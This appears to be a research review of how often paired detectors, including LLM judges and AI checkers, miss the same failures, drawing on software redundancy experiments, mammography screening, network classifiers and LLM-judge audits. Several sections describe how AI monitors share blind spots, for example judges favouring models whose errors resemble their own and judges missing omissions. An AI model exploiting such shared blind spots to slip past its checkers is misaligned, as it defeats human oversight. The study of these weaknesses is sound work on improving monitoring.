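| Hard | 200 | 42% (84) | 80% (160) | 33.6% (67.2) |
| All | 1,000 | 10% (100) | 20% (200) | 6.8% (68) |

Multiplying the two miss rates gives the correct number of shared misses within the easy row and within the hard row, but not in the bottom row, where it gives 20 even though the rows add up to 68. A correlation of 0.4 produces that total, and here the correlation comes entirely from the variation in difficulty.

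Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed this idea for computer programs written separately to the same specification. They define the difficulty of an input x, θ(x), as the share of all the programs that programmers might write which would fail on it. If two programs are independent draws from that population, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives:

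P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared average. A variance can't be negative, so on average a pair of programs does no better than that, and matches it only if practically every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

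The gap can be much larger when hard inputs are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which one input makes up 99% of use and every program handles it correctly. Each of the other inputs causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together about three times in 100,000 uses, but in the example they do so 370 times.

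Littlewood and colleagues also describe a later version of the model, in which the two programs are developed by different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for the other, so this version replaces the variance with the covariance of the two difficulties, which can be negative. In the two-class example, suppose that B's 200 hard failures are all easy for A, and that A's hard failures are all easy for B. The miss rates are still 10% and 20%, but the detectors share only 8 misses, fewer than if their errors were independent. This is the best argument for choosing a second detector that works very differently from the first. However, Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

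### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Aerospace and railway engineers were already relying on separately written programs when these models appeared. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and the system uses the majority result. To test such software with less manual checking, some engineers proposed running two versions on many inputs and treating the output as correct whenever the versions agreed. This is disagreement-only review applied to programs, and it depends just as heavily on the versions not making the same mistakes.

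In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran each program on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program.

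Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two of those inputs. Every shared fault found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a common education didn't explain the overlap.

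Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. But programs with the same mistake didn't always fail together, and the cosine mistake caused simultaneous failures on only eight inputs. Many other simultaneous failures came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. Two detectors can likewise miss the same failure for different reasons, so you can't tell how often they both miss a failure by comparing their designs.

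The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the programming process had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small, and that a more rigorous UCLA experiment had found hardly any identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates were available. The newer UCLA study's specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for their own, but the extra pages prescribed algorithms and so made the programs more alike. The study also counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs.

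Later evidence favoured Knight and Leveson on independence. A NASA-led project with 20 programs from four universities reached the same conclusion. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, both co-wrote the resulting paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

The critics objected that simultaneous failures are dangerous only if the programs give the same wrong answer, because different wrong answers would show up as a disagreement. This objection has some merit for programs, but it doesn't apply to detectors because a detector has only two possible verdicts. Two detectors that miss the same failure always give the same wrong answer.

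Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their finding might not extend to other programs, since the ones they tested were short and written by students. Littlewood and colleagues point out that redundancy still helped in the same data. Groups of three programs voting by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. The experiment is therefore evidence against assuming independence, but much weaker evidence of how much failures will overlap elsewhere. The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to write extra versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes.

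### Shared difficulty and shared causes

To rule out a flawed specification as an explanation for the overlap, Knight and Leveson used a specification that had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. A flawed specification would have been a shared cause, meaning something that leads separate programs to make the same error even on an otherwise easy case. Automated detectors can have several shared causes of error. If a chatbot quotes the wrong account balance and neither detector can see the account, both will pass the reply. If both follow a written definition of failure that omits a rule the experts apply, both will pass every breach of that rule. Detectors that learned from the same examples may also miss the same failures.

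The remedy depends on why the detectors miss the same failures. Suppose the operator adds a third detector with the same miss rates as B on easy and hard failures. If the 68 shared misses are due to difficulty alone, as in the two-class table, the third detector has an independent chance of catching each one and reduces the number to about 54. If they all occur because the detectors lack an account record, a third detector without that record will catch none of them. Giving the record to one of the existing detectors could expose most of them.

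In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Littlewood and colleagues note that an input's difficulty depends on how developers build the programs. Replies in a dialect missing from both detectors' training data are hard for those detectors, though perhaps not for a person who speaks it.

McDonnell and colleagues attribute the high correlation between their two classifiers to shared input features and training data, even though the classifiers used quite different methods. Gorbett and colleagues tested the role of shared training data in another setting. They trained pairs of probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to judge whether claims were true. Training the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation of their errors by only 0.043 for one type of probe and did not lower it for the other, so shared examples explained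 little of the correlation. But the underlying language models were unchanged, so any overlap in the text they had learned from remained.

Giving the detectors different evidence is a more promising way to reduce shared causes of error than applying different methods to the same evidence. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, the assumption that two diagnostic tests err independently is reasonable only if they depend on different biology, as when one looks for visible tissue damage and the other is a genetic test. The hospital audit by Flanders and colleagues followed the same principle, although both the software and the radiologist could still miss a very faint bleed.

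A second detector whose errors are very different from A's may still be a poor choice if it makes too many. If A misses 10% of 1,000 failures, a second detector that makes independent errors and misses 70% would leave 70 shared misses, two more than B leaves at a correlation of 0.4.

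## What do studies that checked the agreed cases find?

Auditors rarely learn whether their detectors were right when they agreed. To find out, they must pay an expert to read a sample of the agreed cases, wait for missed failures to be discovered, or run the detectors on data with known answers. Five studies that used one of these methods found error rates among agreed cases ranging from under 1% to, in one group of cases, more than half.

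### Product labels that nobody disputed

The product-label audit by Scarinci and colleagues at Amazon comes closest to testing disagreement-only review. The panel of 21 LLM-judge configurations contradicted 1,416 of the 12,726 labels, and an expert found that 946 of those labels were wrong. That is about two in three, compared with one in 20 in the numerical example, largely because wrong labels were nearly ten times as common in the audit as failures are in the example.

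For the extra check of 400 agreed labels, the team drew 100 that all 21 configurations had endorsed and 300 on which at least one had dissented. The expert overturned 12 labels (3.0%), all of them among the 300. Unanimous votes accounted for 40.8% of the endorsed labels but only a quarter of the sample, so the team weighted the two groups by their true shares:

error rate among agreed labels = 0.408 × 0% + 0.592 × 4.0% = 2.37%

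That rate implies about 268 wrong labels among the 11,310 that the panel endorsed.

| | Labels | Wrong labels | Wrong labels that experts corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disputed | 1,416 | 946 | 946 |
| Agreed | 11,310 | about 268 | 0 |
| All | 12,726 | about 1,214 | 946 (78%) |

The expert removed about 78% of the errors by reading 11% of the labels. A random selection of the same size, 1,416 labels, would have contained only about 135 errors. If the expert judged the disputed labels correctly, all the remaining errors, 2.1% of the dataset, are among the agreed labels.

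Without the sample, the team would have overestimated the accuracy of both the original labels and the panel. If every agreed label is counted as right, the original labels are 92.6% accurate and the panel is 95.0% accurate. Accounting for errors among the agreed labels lowers these figures to 90.5% and about 92.9%.

These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only twelve overturned labels. The 95% confidence interval for labels with a split vote runs from 1.8% to 6.2%. The number of hidden errors could therefore be from about 120 to 415, and the share that review removed could be from 70% to 89%. The expert was also unsure about six labels, and counting those as errors would raise the remaining error rate from 2.1% to about 3%.

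The expert saw the panel's label before judging it, which may have encouraged agreement. A second annotator relabelled all 400 without seeing the panel's labels and overturned only five, which would imply about 110 hidden errors. However, the paper reports that the two annotators agreed on 395 labels, but if the expert overturned 12 and the second annotator five, they can have agreed on at most 393.

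Finding the remaining errors would take far more work than finding the first 946. An expert would have to read about 6,700 agreed labels with a split vote, and only about one in 25 would be wrong. The unanimous labels may contain errors too, since finding none in a sample of 100 doesn't rule out errors in the other 4,500.

The panel was also less varied than its size suggests. Scarinci and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between the errors of any two configurations. They estimate that n judges with an average correlation of r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes, which is about 2.6 for the 21 judges. The correlation averaged 0.53 between configurations that used the same model with different prompts and 0.34 between those that used different models, so rewording the prompt added little independence.

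### Cancers that surfaced after screening

Warren and colleagues found shared misses by using later cancer diagnoses instead of having the agreed cases reread. They took the mammograms of 45,602 women from two London screening centres and counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. They then compared two pairs of detectors. One pair was the two human readers who originally read each mammogram, and the other was the first of those readers and Google's mammography AI.

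| When the cancer surfaced | Cancers | Both human readers passed | First reader and AI both passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the screening itself | 352 | 0 | 3 (0.9%) |
| Between screenings | 136 | 115 (84.6%) | 92 (67.6%) |
| At the next screening | 235 | 205 (87.2%) | 155 (66.0%) |
| All | 723 | 320 (44%) | 250 (35%) |

Both readers passed 320 of the 723 cancers. The zero in the first row is there by definition, because screening can only detect a cancer if at least one reader flags it. A service that kept records of only the 352 cancers that screening detected would therefore conclude that its two readers never missed the same one.

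The second and third rows favour the AI, since they contain only cancers that the original human screening had missed. The bottom row is a fairer comparison, and it still shows 70 fewer shared misses with the AI. Some of that gain may be because the AI read without knowing the first reader's verdict. Kelly and colleagues note that the second human reader at both centres could see that verdict, which may have led some second readers to repeat the first reader's misses. The human-AI pair and the human-human pair also missed different cancers. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues across five services, a human and the AI found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that two humans had found.

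The human reader, however, caught few of the cancers the AI missed. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI flagged about 61% of the cancers at these two centres, so it missed about 39%. The AI and the first reader both missed 35% of the cancers. Coverage, the share of the AI's misses that the reader caught, was therefore 1 − 0.35/0.39, or roughly a tenth.

Many of the missed cancers were probably invisible on the screening mammograms, so even an ideal expert would have missed them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women whose cancers were diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists found no abnormality in 82 of the 119 cases (69%), even in retrospect. If the London cancers were similar, only about 42 of the 136 diagnosed between screenings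 would have been visible.

Some of the AI's apparent successes were also lucky. It flagged 27% of the cancers that were found between screenings, but marked the right place in only 16%. The table therefore overstates how many visible cancers each pair missed, and probably the AI's advantage too.

With the AI as second reader, the centre that arbitrated only disagreements sent 9.4% of women to arbitration, and the centre that arbitrated every recall sent 13.8%. Arbitrating every recall couldn't catch cancers that both detectors missed. At each centre, both detectors had missed 46 of the 68 cancers that surfaced between screenings.

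Using the AI halved the number of ordinary readings, from 91,204 to 45,602, but raised the number of arbitrations from 3,449 to 5,283. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 36% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 44% at the other, counting each arbitration as five ordinary readings. Applying that weighting to their published counts gives smaller savings: about 33% and 34%. The AI couldn't process 8.7% of the women originally selected, who would still need two human readers. Arbitrators overruled many of the AI's correct flags, so the extra arbitrations caught fewer cancers than readers might expect from the table.

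### Network records with known answers

McDonnell and colleagues tested two classifiers on 82,332 network traffic records, a mix of real normal traffic and simulated attacks. They could count shared errors exactly because the correct severity level of every record was known. The classifiers agreed on about 71,000 records and were wrong on 9,722 of those, or nearly one in seven. Both were wrong on 13.4% of all records, three and a half times the share that independent errors would produce. In most of these cases they gave the same wrong answer.

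With four severity levels, two classifiers can both be wrong and still disagree. This happened on about 1,300 records, or 12% of those where both were wrong. On the other 88%, they chose the same wrong level. For multiple-choice questions about images, *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% by chance. In the product-label audit, where a text could support an attribute, contradict it or leave it open, 160 of the 946 confirmed errors were found only because the panel and the original label were wrong in different ways. If detectors can only flag or pass, they always agree when both are wrong, so reviewing disagreements cannot reveal those errors.

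Records on which the classifiers agreed accounted for 90.6% of the dangerous errors, those that understated a record's severity. That figure overstates the proportion of the classifiers' original dangerous errors that occurred where they agreed, because McDonnell and colleagues counted the errors after the system had adopted the more severe verdict in every disagreement. This override eliminated 92.8% of the dangerous errors among the disagreements and left 168, so there must have been about 2,330 before it.

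| Dangerous errors | Before the override | After the override |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classifiers disagreed | about 2,330 | 168 |
| Classifiers agreed | 1,625 | 1,625 |
| Share on agreed records | 41% | 90.6% |

Another of the team's results supports this reconstruction. Averaging the two classifiers' probabilities, with no override, produced dangerous errors on 4.80% of records. That is about 3,950 errors, almost exactly the total in the table before the override.

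A perfect override would have raised the share to 100% without changing the verdict on any agreed record. The same would happen with independent detectors. In the numerical example, experts correct the 260 failures among the disagreements, so all 20 failures that remain unseen are shared misses. The agreed records' share of errors before anyone resolves the disagreements is a better measure of what agreement hides. That share was 41% of dangerous errors for the network classifiers and 22% of wrong labels in the product audit. In the numerical example it is 7%, or 20 of the 280 failures that at least one detector misses.

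When the team strengthened the random forest and disagreements fell, the correlation between the two classifiers' errors rose from 0.584 to 0.612. McDonnell and colleagues conclude that better models can weaken this kind of monitoring because they agree more often, including when they are wrong. The evidence is suggestive but slight. The team changed the number of trees and the inputs together, so it isn't clear which change mattered. The system with the larger forest also caught more of the most severe attacks (74.4% compared with 72.5%). On the hospital readmission data, the correlation rose only from 0.279 to 0.283, which is within the margin of error.

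Replacing one of the classifiers had much larger effects. The team swapped the one that looks up similar cases for a support vector machine, which learns boundaries between the classes. The results went in opposite directions on the two datasets:

| | Error correlation | Disagreements | Change in dangerous errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network records | 0.612 to 0.518 | 13.8% to 23.1% | −0.64 points |
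| Hospital readmissions | 0.283 to 0.696 | 45.0% to 21.4% | +3.1 points |

The same change of method made the detectors' errors less alike on one dataset and much more alike on the other. So an operator can't choose a second detector just by picking a different type of algorithm, and has to measure how the two detectors' errors overlap on its own data.

Uncertainty in the classifiers' probabilities flagged some of their shared errors. If both classifiers rated a record as normal but their combined probabilities were uncertain enough, the system sent it to an analyst. This rule selected 6.8% of all records. If the analysts judged all of them correctly, it would cut dangerous errors from 2.18% to 1.70% of records, removing about a quarter of the dangerous errors on which the classifiers agreed.

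### Two runs of the same model

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) audited CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known software vulnerability. The two detectors were separate runs of one language model with the same prompt. Each run checked whether a task's description, patch and program versions all matched the same defect, then gave the task one of five labels, either "no inconsistency found" or one of four kinds of inconsistency. The two runs agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the other 107.

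Reviewers who had not seen the labels then re-read 90 of the 1,400 agreed tasks, with two reviewers for each task. This led to two corrections, a raw error rate of 2.2%. But the sample deliberately overrepresented the rarer labels, so the raw rate is misleading. Both errors were among 25 tasks drawn from a group of 149 with the same label. Weighting by the size of that group gives 149/1,400 × 2/25, or 0.85%, which is about 12 wrong labels in the 1,400.

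In both errors, the two runs reported an inconsistency that did not exist. In one task, the runs relied on an incomplete patch and overlooked a later repair already in the fixed program. In the other, they treated a bug in one function as covered by a description that named a different function.

The opposite error, here a flawed task that both runs passed, matters more in most audits. The reviewers found none, but they re-read only 40 of the 1,134 tasks that both runs passed. Ding and Wu calculate that the error rate could still be as high as about 7.5%, or 85 flawed tasks.

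Even the estimate of 12 wrong labels suggests that the runs' errors were correlated. In 103 of the 107 disputes exactly one run was right, and in the other four neither was. With the 12 agreed errors included, each run was wrong on about 67 tasks on average, and both were wrong on about 16. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about three.

### When one detector learns from the other

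The worst result for agreed cases comes from a pair of detectors in which one was trained on the other's labels. In *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings*, Jain, Fütterer and colleagues (2026) trained a program to separate teachers' speech from students' speech, using labels from written transcripts. An annotator who could see neither the program's label nor the transcript's then listened to 5,000 short audio clips, including some on which the two agreed.

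When the program and the transcript agreed that a student was speaking, they were wrong for 56.5% of the audited time, during which the annotator heard the teacher or no speech. They were mostly right when they agreed that the teacher was speaking, so a single error rate for all the agreed clips would have hidden the high error rate for student speech.

The transcripts recorded when each speaker began but not when they stopped, so a student's turn ran until the next recorded speaker and could include pauses and brief remarks by the teacher. A program trained on such labels can learn the same mistakes. The 56.5% figure is limited because it relies on one annotator and covers whole turns. In their main evaluation, Jain and colleagues use only the first four seconds of each turn, where the transcripts are more reliable.

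### What each kind of check can establish

The four studies of labels, mammograms, network records and benchmark tasks differ in how they established the truth and in how many agreed cases they covered:

| Study | How the truth became known | Agreed cases checked | Share wrong |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Scarinci and colleagues | Expert read a sample | 400 of 11,310 | 2.4% |
| Warren and colleagues, first reader and AI | 39 months of follow-up | all 39,800 or so that both passed | 0.6% |
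| McDonnell and colleagues | Answers already on record | all 71,000 or so | 13.7% |
| Ding and Wu | Experts read a sample | 90 of 1,400 | 0.85% |

An operator can't apply any of these rates to another system, because they depend heavily on how common errors were. Only 1.6% of the screened women had a cancer that surfaced within 39 months, whereas each network classifier was wrong on nearly a fifth of records.

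Data with known answers allow the most complete count of errors, including how often both detectors make the same mistake and how that changes when one of them is replaced. But these data may not resemble a deployed system's outputs, and the recorded answers can be wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* found 134 questions on which every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option and the official answer was different. Human reviewers would have to decide whether the models or the official answers were wrong.

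Follow-up can reveal failures that every reader missed, without relying on a reviewer's opinion of the agreed cases. But it is slow, and the results include cancers that nobody could have seen at the time. It also works only for failures that eventually become apparent, as cancers usually do. A wrong product label could stay in a catalogue for years without anyone noticing.

To learn about this week's outputs, an operator will usually need experts to read a sample of the agreed cases, but such samples contain very few errors. The estimate for the product labels depends on 12 overturned labels, and the one for CyberGym depends on two. The choice of agreed cases also matters. Ding and Wu used 50 of their 90 re-readings on tasks that both runs had flagged, and found two false alarms there. An operator who is mainly worried about shared misses should spend most of the readings on cases that both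 detectors passed, even though nearly all of them will be sound.

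## How correlated are the errors of AI systems and their automated checkers?

Language models serve as the checker in many audits, and often as the audited system too. Studies have found average correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.55 between the errors of different language models. In the numerical example, correlations in that range would raise the shared misses from 20 to between 50 and 86. But most of these studies calculated the correlation over every question in a test, not just over true failures, so an operator can't use their figures directly in the shared-miss formula.

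### Models that choose the same wrong answer

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, which is slightly different from correlation. It covered 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. On HELM, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

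More accurate models made more similar errors. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often, whoever made them. On the Hugging Face data, the effect of sharing a company was larger (6.6 points) and the effect of accuracy was smaller (5 points). Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points.

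This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. It is useful mainly for checkers that choose among several answers, since two detectors that can only flag or pass always agree when both are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that also corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree on most questions simply by both being right:

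similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of questions, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. When two models are equally accurate and there are two possible answers, their similarity equals the correlation between their errors over all questions. The full measure also handles questions with more options, where it counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

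Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, which gives little support to the explanation that good models fail together because they fail only on hard questions.

They also had models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were right. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was right more often on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). The preference remained after the team allowed for differences in accuracy. A checker that resembles the audited system is therefore likely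 to pass too many of its failures. Most of the models in both studies are now about two years old.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLM judges from seven model families classify whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The label chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct, and each judge got between 28% and 36% of the pairs wrong. Over all 1,000 pairs, the errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391.

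Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with the formula that Scarinci and colleagues applied to their 21 judge configurations. It comes from the variance of an average. If each of n judges' errors has variance v and every two judges have correlation r, the variance of their average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For independent judges it would be v/n. The correlated panel is therefore as steady as a smaller independent one:

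effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

As n grows, the result approaches 1/r. At this correlation, five judges are worth nearly two independent votes, and a panel of any size would be worth less than 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On about 29 of the 51, they also chose the same wrong label. An operator who accepted every unanimous verdict would have accepted 319 labels, and about 29 of them (9.1%) would have been wrong.

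### Why a more accurate checker can beat a more different one

Gorbett and colleagues measured errors only among false claims, which correspond to true failures, so their results fit the shared-miss formula. They tested 15 open models on five datasets, using two types of probe to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. On average, disagreement exposed only about two-fifths of the better probe's errors.

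Pairing models from different families, such as a Llama with a Qwen, made their errors less correlated but hardly changed the share of false claims that both models accepted. With one type of probe, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, and that share fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

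Some of the models that appeared only in mixed pairs were less accurate than the rest, which made mixed pairs look worse. When the team kept only the three families with more than one model, the correlation for the first type of probe fell from 0.364 to 0.295. The two terms of the formula then changed as follows:

| Share of false claims | Same family | Different families |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overlap expected from independent errors | 4.9% | 5.1% |
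| Extra overlap from correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Both models accept the claim | 9.8% | 8.9% |

A lower correlation reduces only the second term, which is half the total here, so cutting the correlation by about a fifth removed only about a tenth of the shared misses. Among models of similar size, even this reduction was not statistically significant. The share of false claims that both models missed ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they belonged to the same family.

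Better accuracy helped more. Shared misses fell from 13.3% with the models' written verdicts to 9.1% with probes of the first type, even though the probes' errors were at least as correlated (0.28 compared with 0.25). Nearly all the improvement came from the first term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%.

The same trade-off appears in the numerical example. Detector A still misses 10% of the 1,000 failures, and the operator can replace detector B:

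| Second detector | Miss rate | ρ among failures | Shared misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B as it stands | 20% | 0.4 | 68 |
| More different, equally accurate | 20% | 0.3 | 56 |
| More different, less accurate | 30% | 0.3 | 71 |
| More accurate, no more different | 10% | 0.4 | 46 |

However, a more accurate checker may also make errors more like those of the audited system, based on the results of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues. In the example, though, the correlation would have to rise from 0.4 to above 0.64 for the more accurate detector to share more misses than B does.

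### Choosing the second detector

Operators who want a less correlated checker usually start by changing the model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared repeated answers from a single model with answers from six models of similar accuracy. The errors of the repeated answers had a correlation of 0.80, and those of the different models 0.42. A second run of the same model, as in the CyberGym audit, is therefore a weak second detector. Moving to another family brings a much smaller improvement, and some other common remedies bring none:

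| Change | Study | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| A different model instead of a repeated run | Chen | 0.80 to 0.42 |
| Another family, mixed questions | Chen | 0.53 to 0.46 |
| Another family, harder questions | Chen | 0.40 to 0.38 |
| Another family, sentence pairs | Kohli | 0.44 to 0.39 |
| Another family, false claims | Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 to 0.26 |
| A reworded prompt | Kohli | 0.39 to 0.39 |
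| Written reasoning before the verdict | Kohli | 0.39 to 0.46 |
| Internal activity instead of written verdicts | Gorbett and colleagues | 0.25 to 0.28 |

The figures from Gorbett and colleagues cover false claims only, and the others cover all questions.

**Another vendor.** Kohli found that the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. But a different vendor may help more when the checker is judging answers that a language model wrote. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models as problem solvers and as checkers. It measured a checker's value as the share of accepted answers that were correct, minus the share of all the solver's answers that were correct. This gain was largest when the checker came from another model family, smaller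 within a family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, but a slightly smaller share of other families' wrong answers.

Gorbett and colleagues may have found less benefit because they used fixed claims that none of the models had written. They suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. An operator whose chatbot runs on one company's model therefore has good reason to choose a checker from a different family, though using different families may do little for two monitors that both judge a third system.

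Kohli changed the prompt for all nine judges at once, rewording the instructions in one test and reversing the order of the labels in another. Neither change reduced the correlation between the judges' errors. Asking the judges to reason in writing first increased it and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. In the product-label audit, rewording the prompt also did little to make errors more independent.

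*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two classifier-like "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and no explanation. All five models scored essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria.

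The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven datasets, 84 in all. The three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on those cases (96%), where independent errors would have produced about 50%. They repeated the Decider's most confident errors 86.5% of the time, compared with an expected 48%. Switching to each vendor's more expensive model lowered these rates only to 94.8% and 79.8%. Confident errors are the worst case for an audit because an operator would be least likely to question them. Across all of Jev's errors, the judges repeated the wrong answer 9 to 34 percentage points more often than expected, depending on the dataset.

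It is unclear how much these checkers differ from language models. The Decider is a modified version of the language model Qwen3.8-27B, and a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna may have labeled part of its training data. TypeSafe does not disclose the training data for its checker, Jev. The study is good evidence that a different form of output doesn't make errors independent, but it is weaker evidence about checkers developed without using a language model.

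A larger panel of judges can't correct a case that every member gets wrong. Chen ran 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of the problems.

An operator can't calculate how often three or more detectors all miss the same failure from their miss rates and pairwise correlations alone. Suppose that three detectors each miss half of all failures, and that any two of them both miss a quarter, as they would if their errors were independent. The share missed by all three could still be as low as zero or as high as a quarter. Miss rates and a correlation are enough when there are only two detectors, but an operator with five must measure directly how often all five miss the same failure.

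Kohli, Gorbett and colleagues, and Rao and Callison-Burch all gave their checkers the same material to judge, so their comparisons don't measure what happens when one checker has information the other lacks. Chen's results illustrate the possible gain. On five of 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested wrote a program that failed. Comparing the models' answers with one another might not have revealed this, but running the programs on test inputs did. Those tests also defined which programs counted as failures, so they were certain to catch them. In a real audit, tests miss any case their writers forgot to include, but the results don't depend on a model's opinion of the code.

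An operator can choose models by how differently they behave instead of relying on vendor names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures this difference with file compression, using responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. It compresses two models' responses to the same prompt, first separately and then joined together. If joining them adds little to the compressed size, the two responses share a lot of structure. The paper repeats the comparison with the characters scrambled to remove the effects of length and character frequency.

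Pairs that differed more on this measure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten unrelated benchmarks, although the relationship was modest (average partial correlation −0.22). Panels of five models selected for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than panels of equally capable models. A panel gave no answer unless three members agreed, so some of the avoided errors probably became cases for an expert. The method needs no labelled data, so it is an easy way to shortlist pairs, but it can't replace measuring how often the chosen pair misses the same failures in the operator's own outputs.

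### Failures that leave nothing to point at

Some failures are hard for LLM judges in general, so switching vendors won't help. Omissions are the clearest example. Many doctors use AI scribes to turn recorded consultations into clinical notes, and in three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges could find omissions when given both the transcript and the note.

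The team made pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. In 293 pairs the faulty note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it had something added or altered. They tested eight judge designs. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues suggest that an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to check.

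Rewording the question, taking several votes and using automatic prompt optimisation changed how readily the judges flagged notes, but did not make them usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Having the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help. A version with separate steps flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. A single-prompt version flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both usually missed the omission if a fact left out of one part of the note appeared elsewhere in it.

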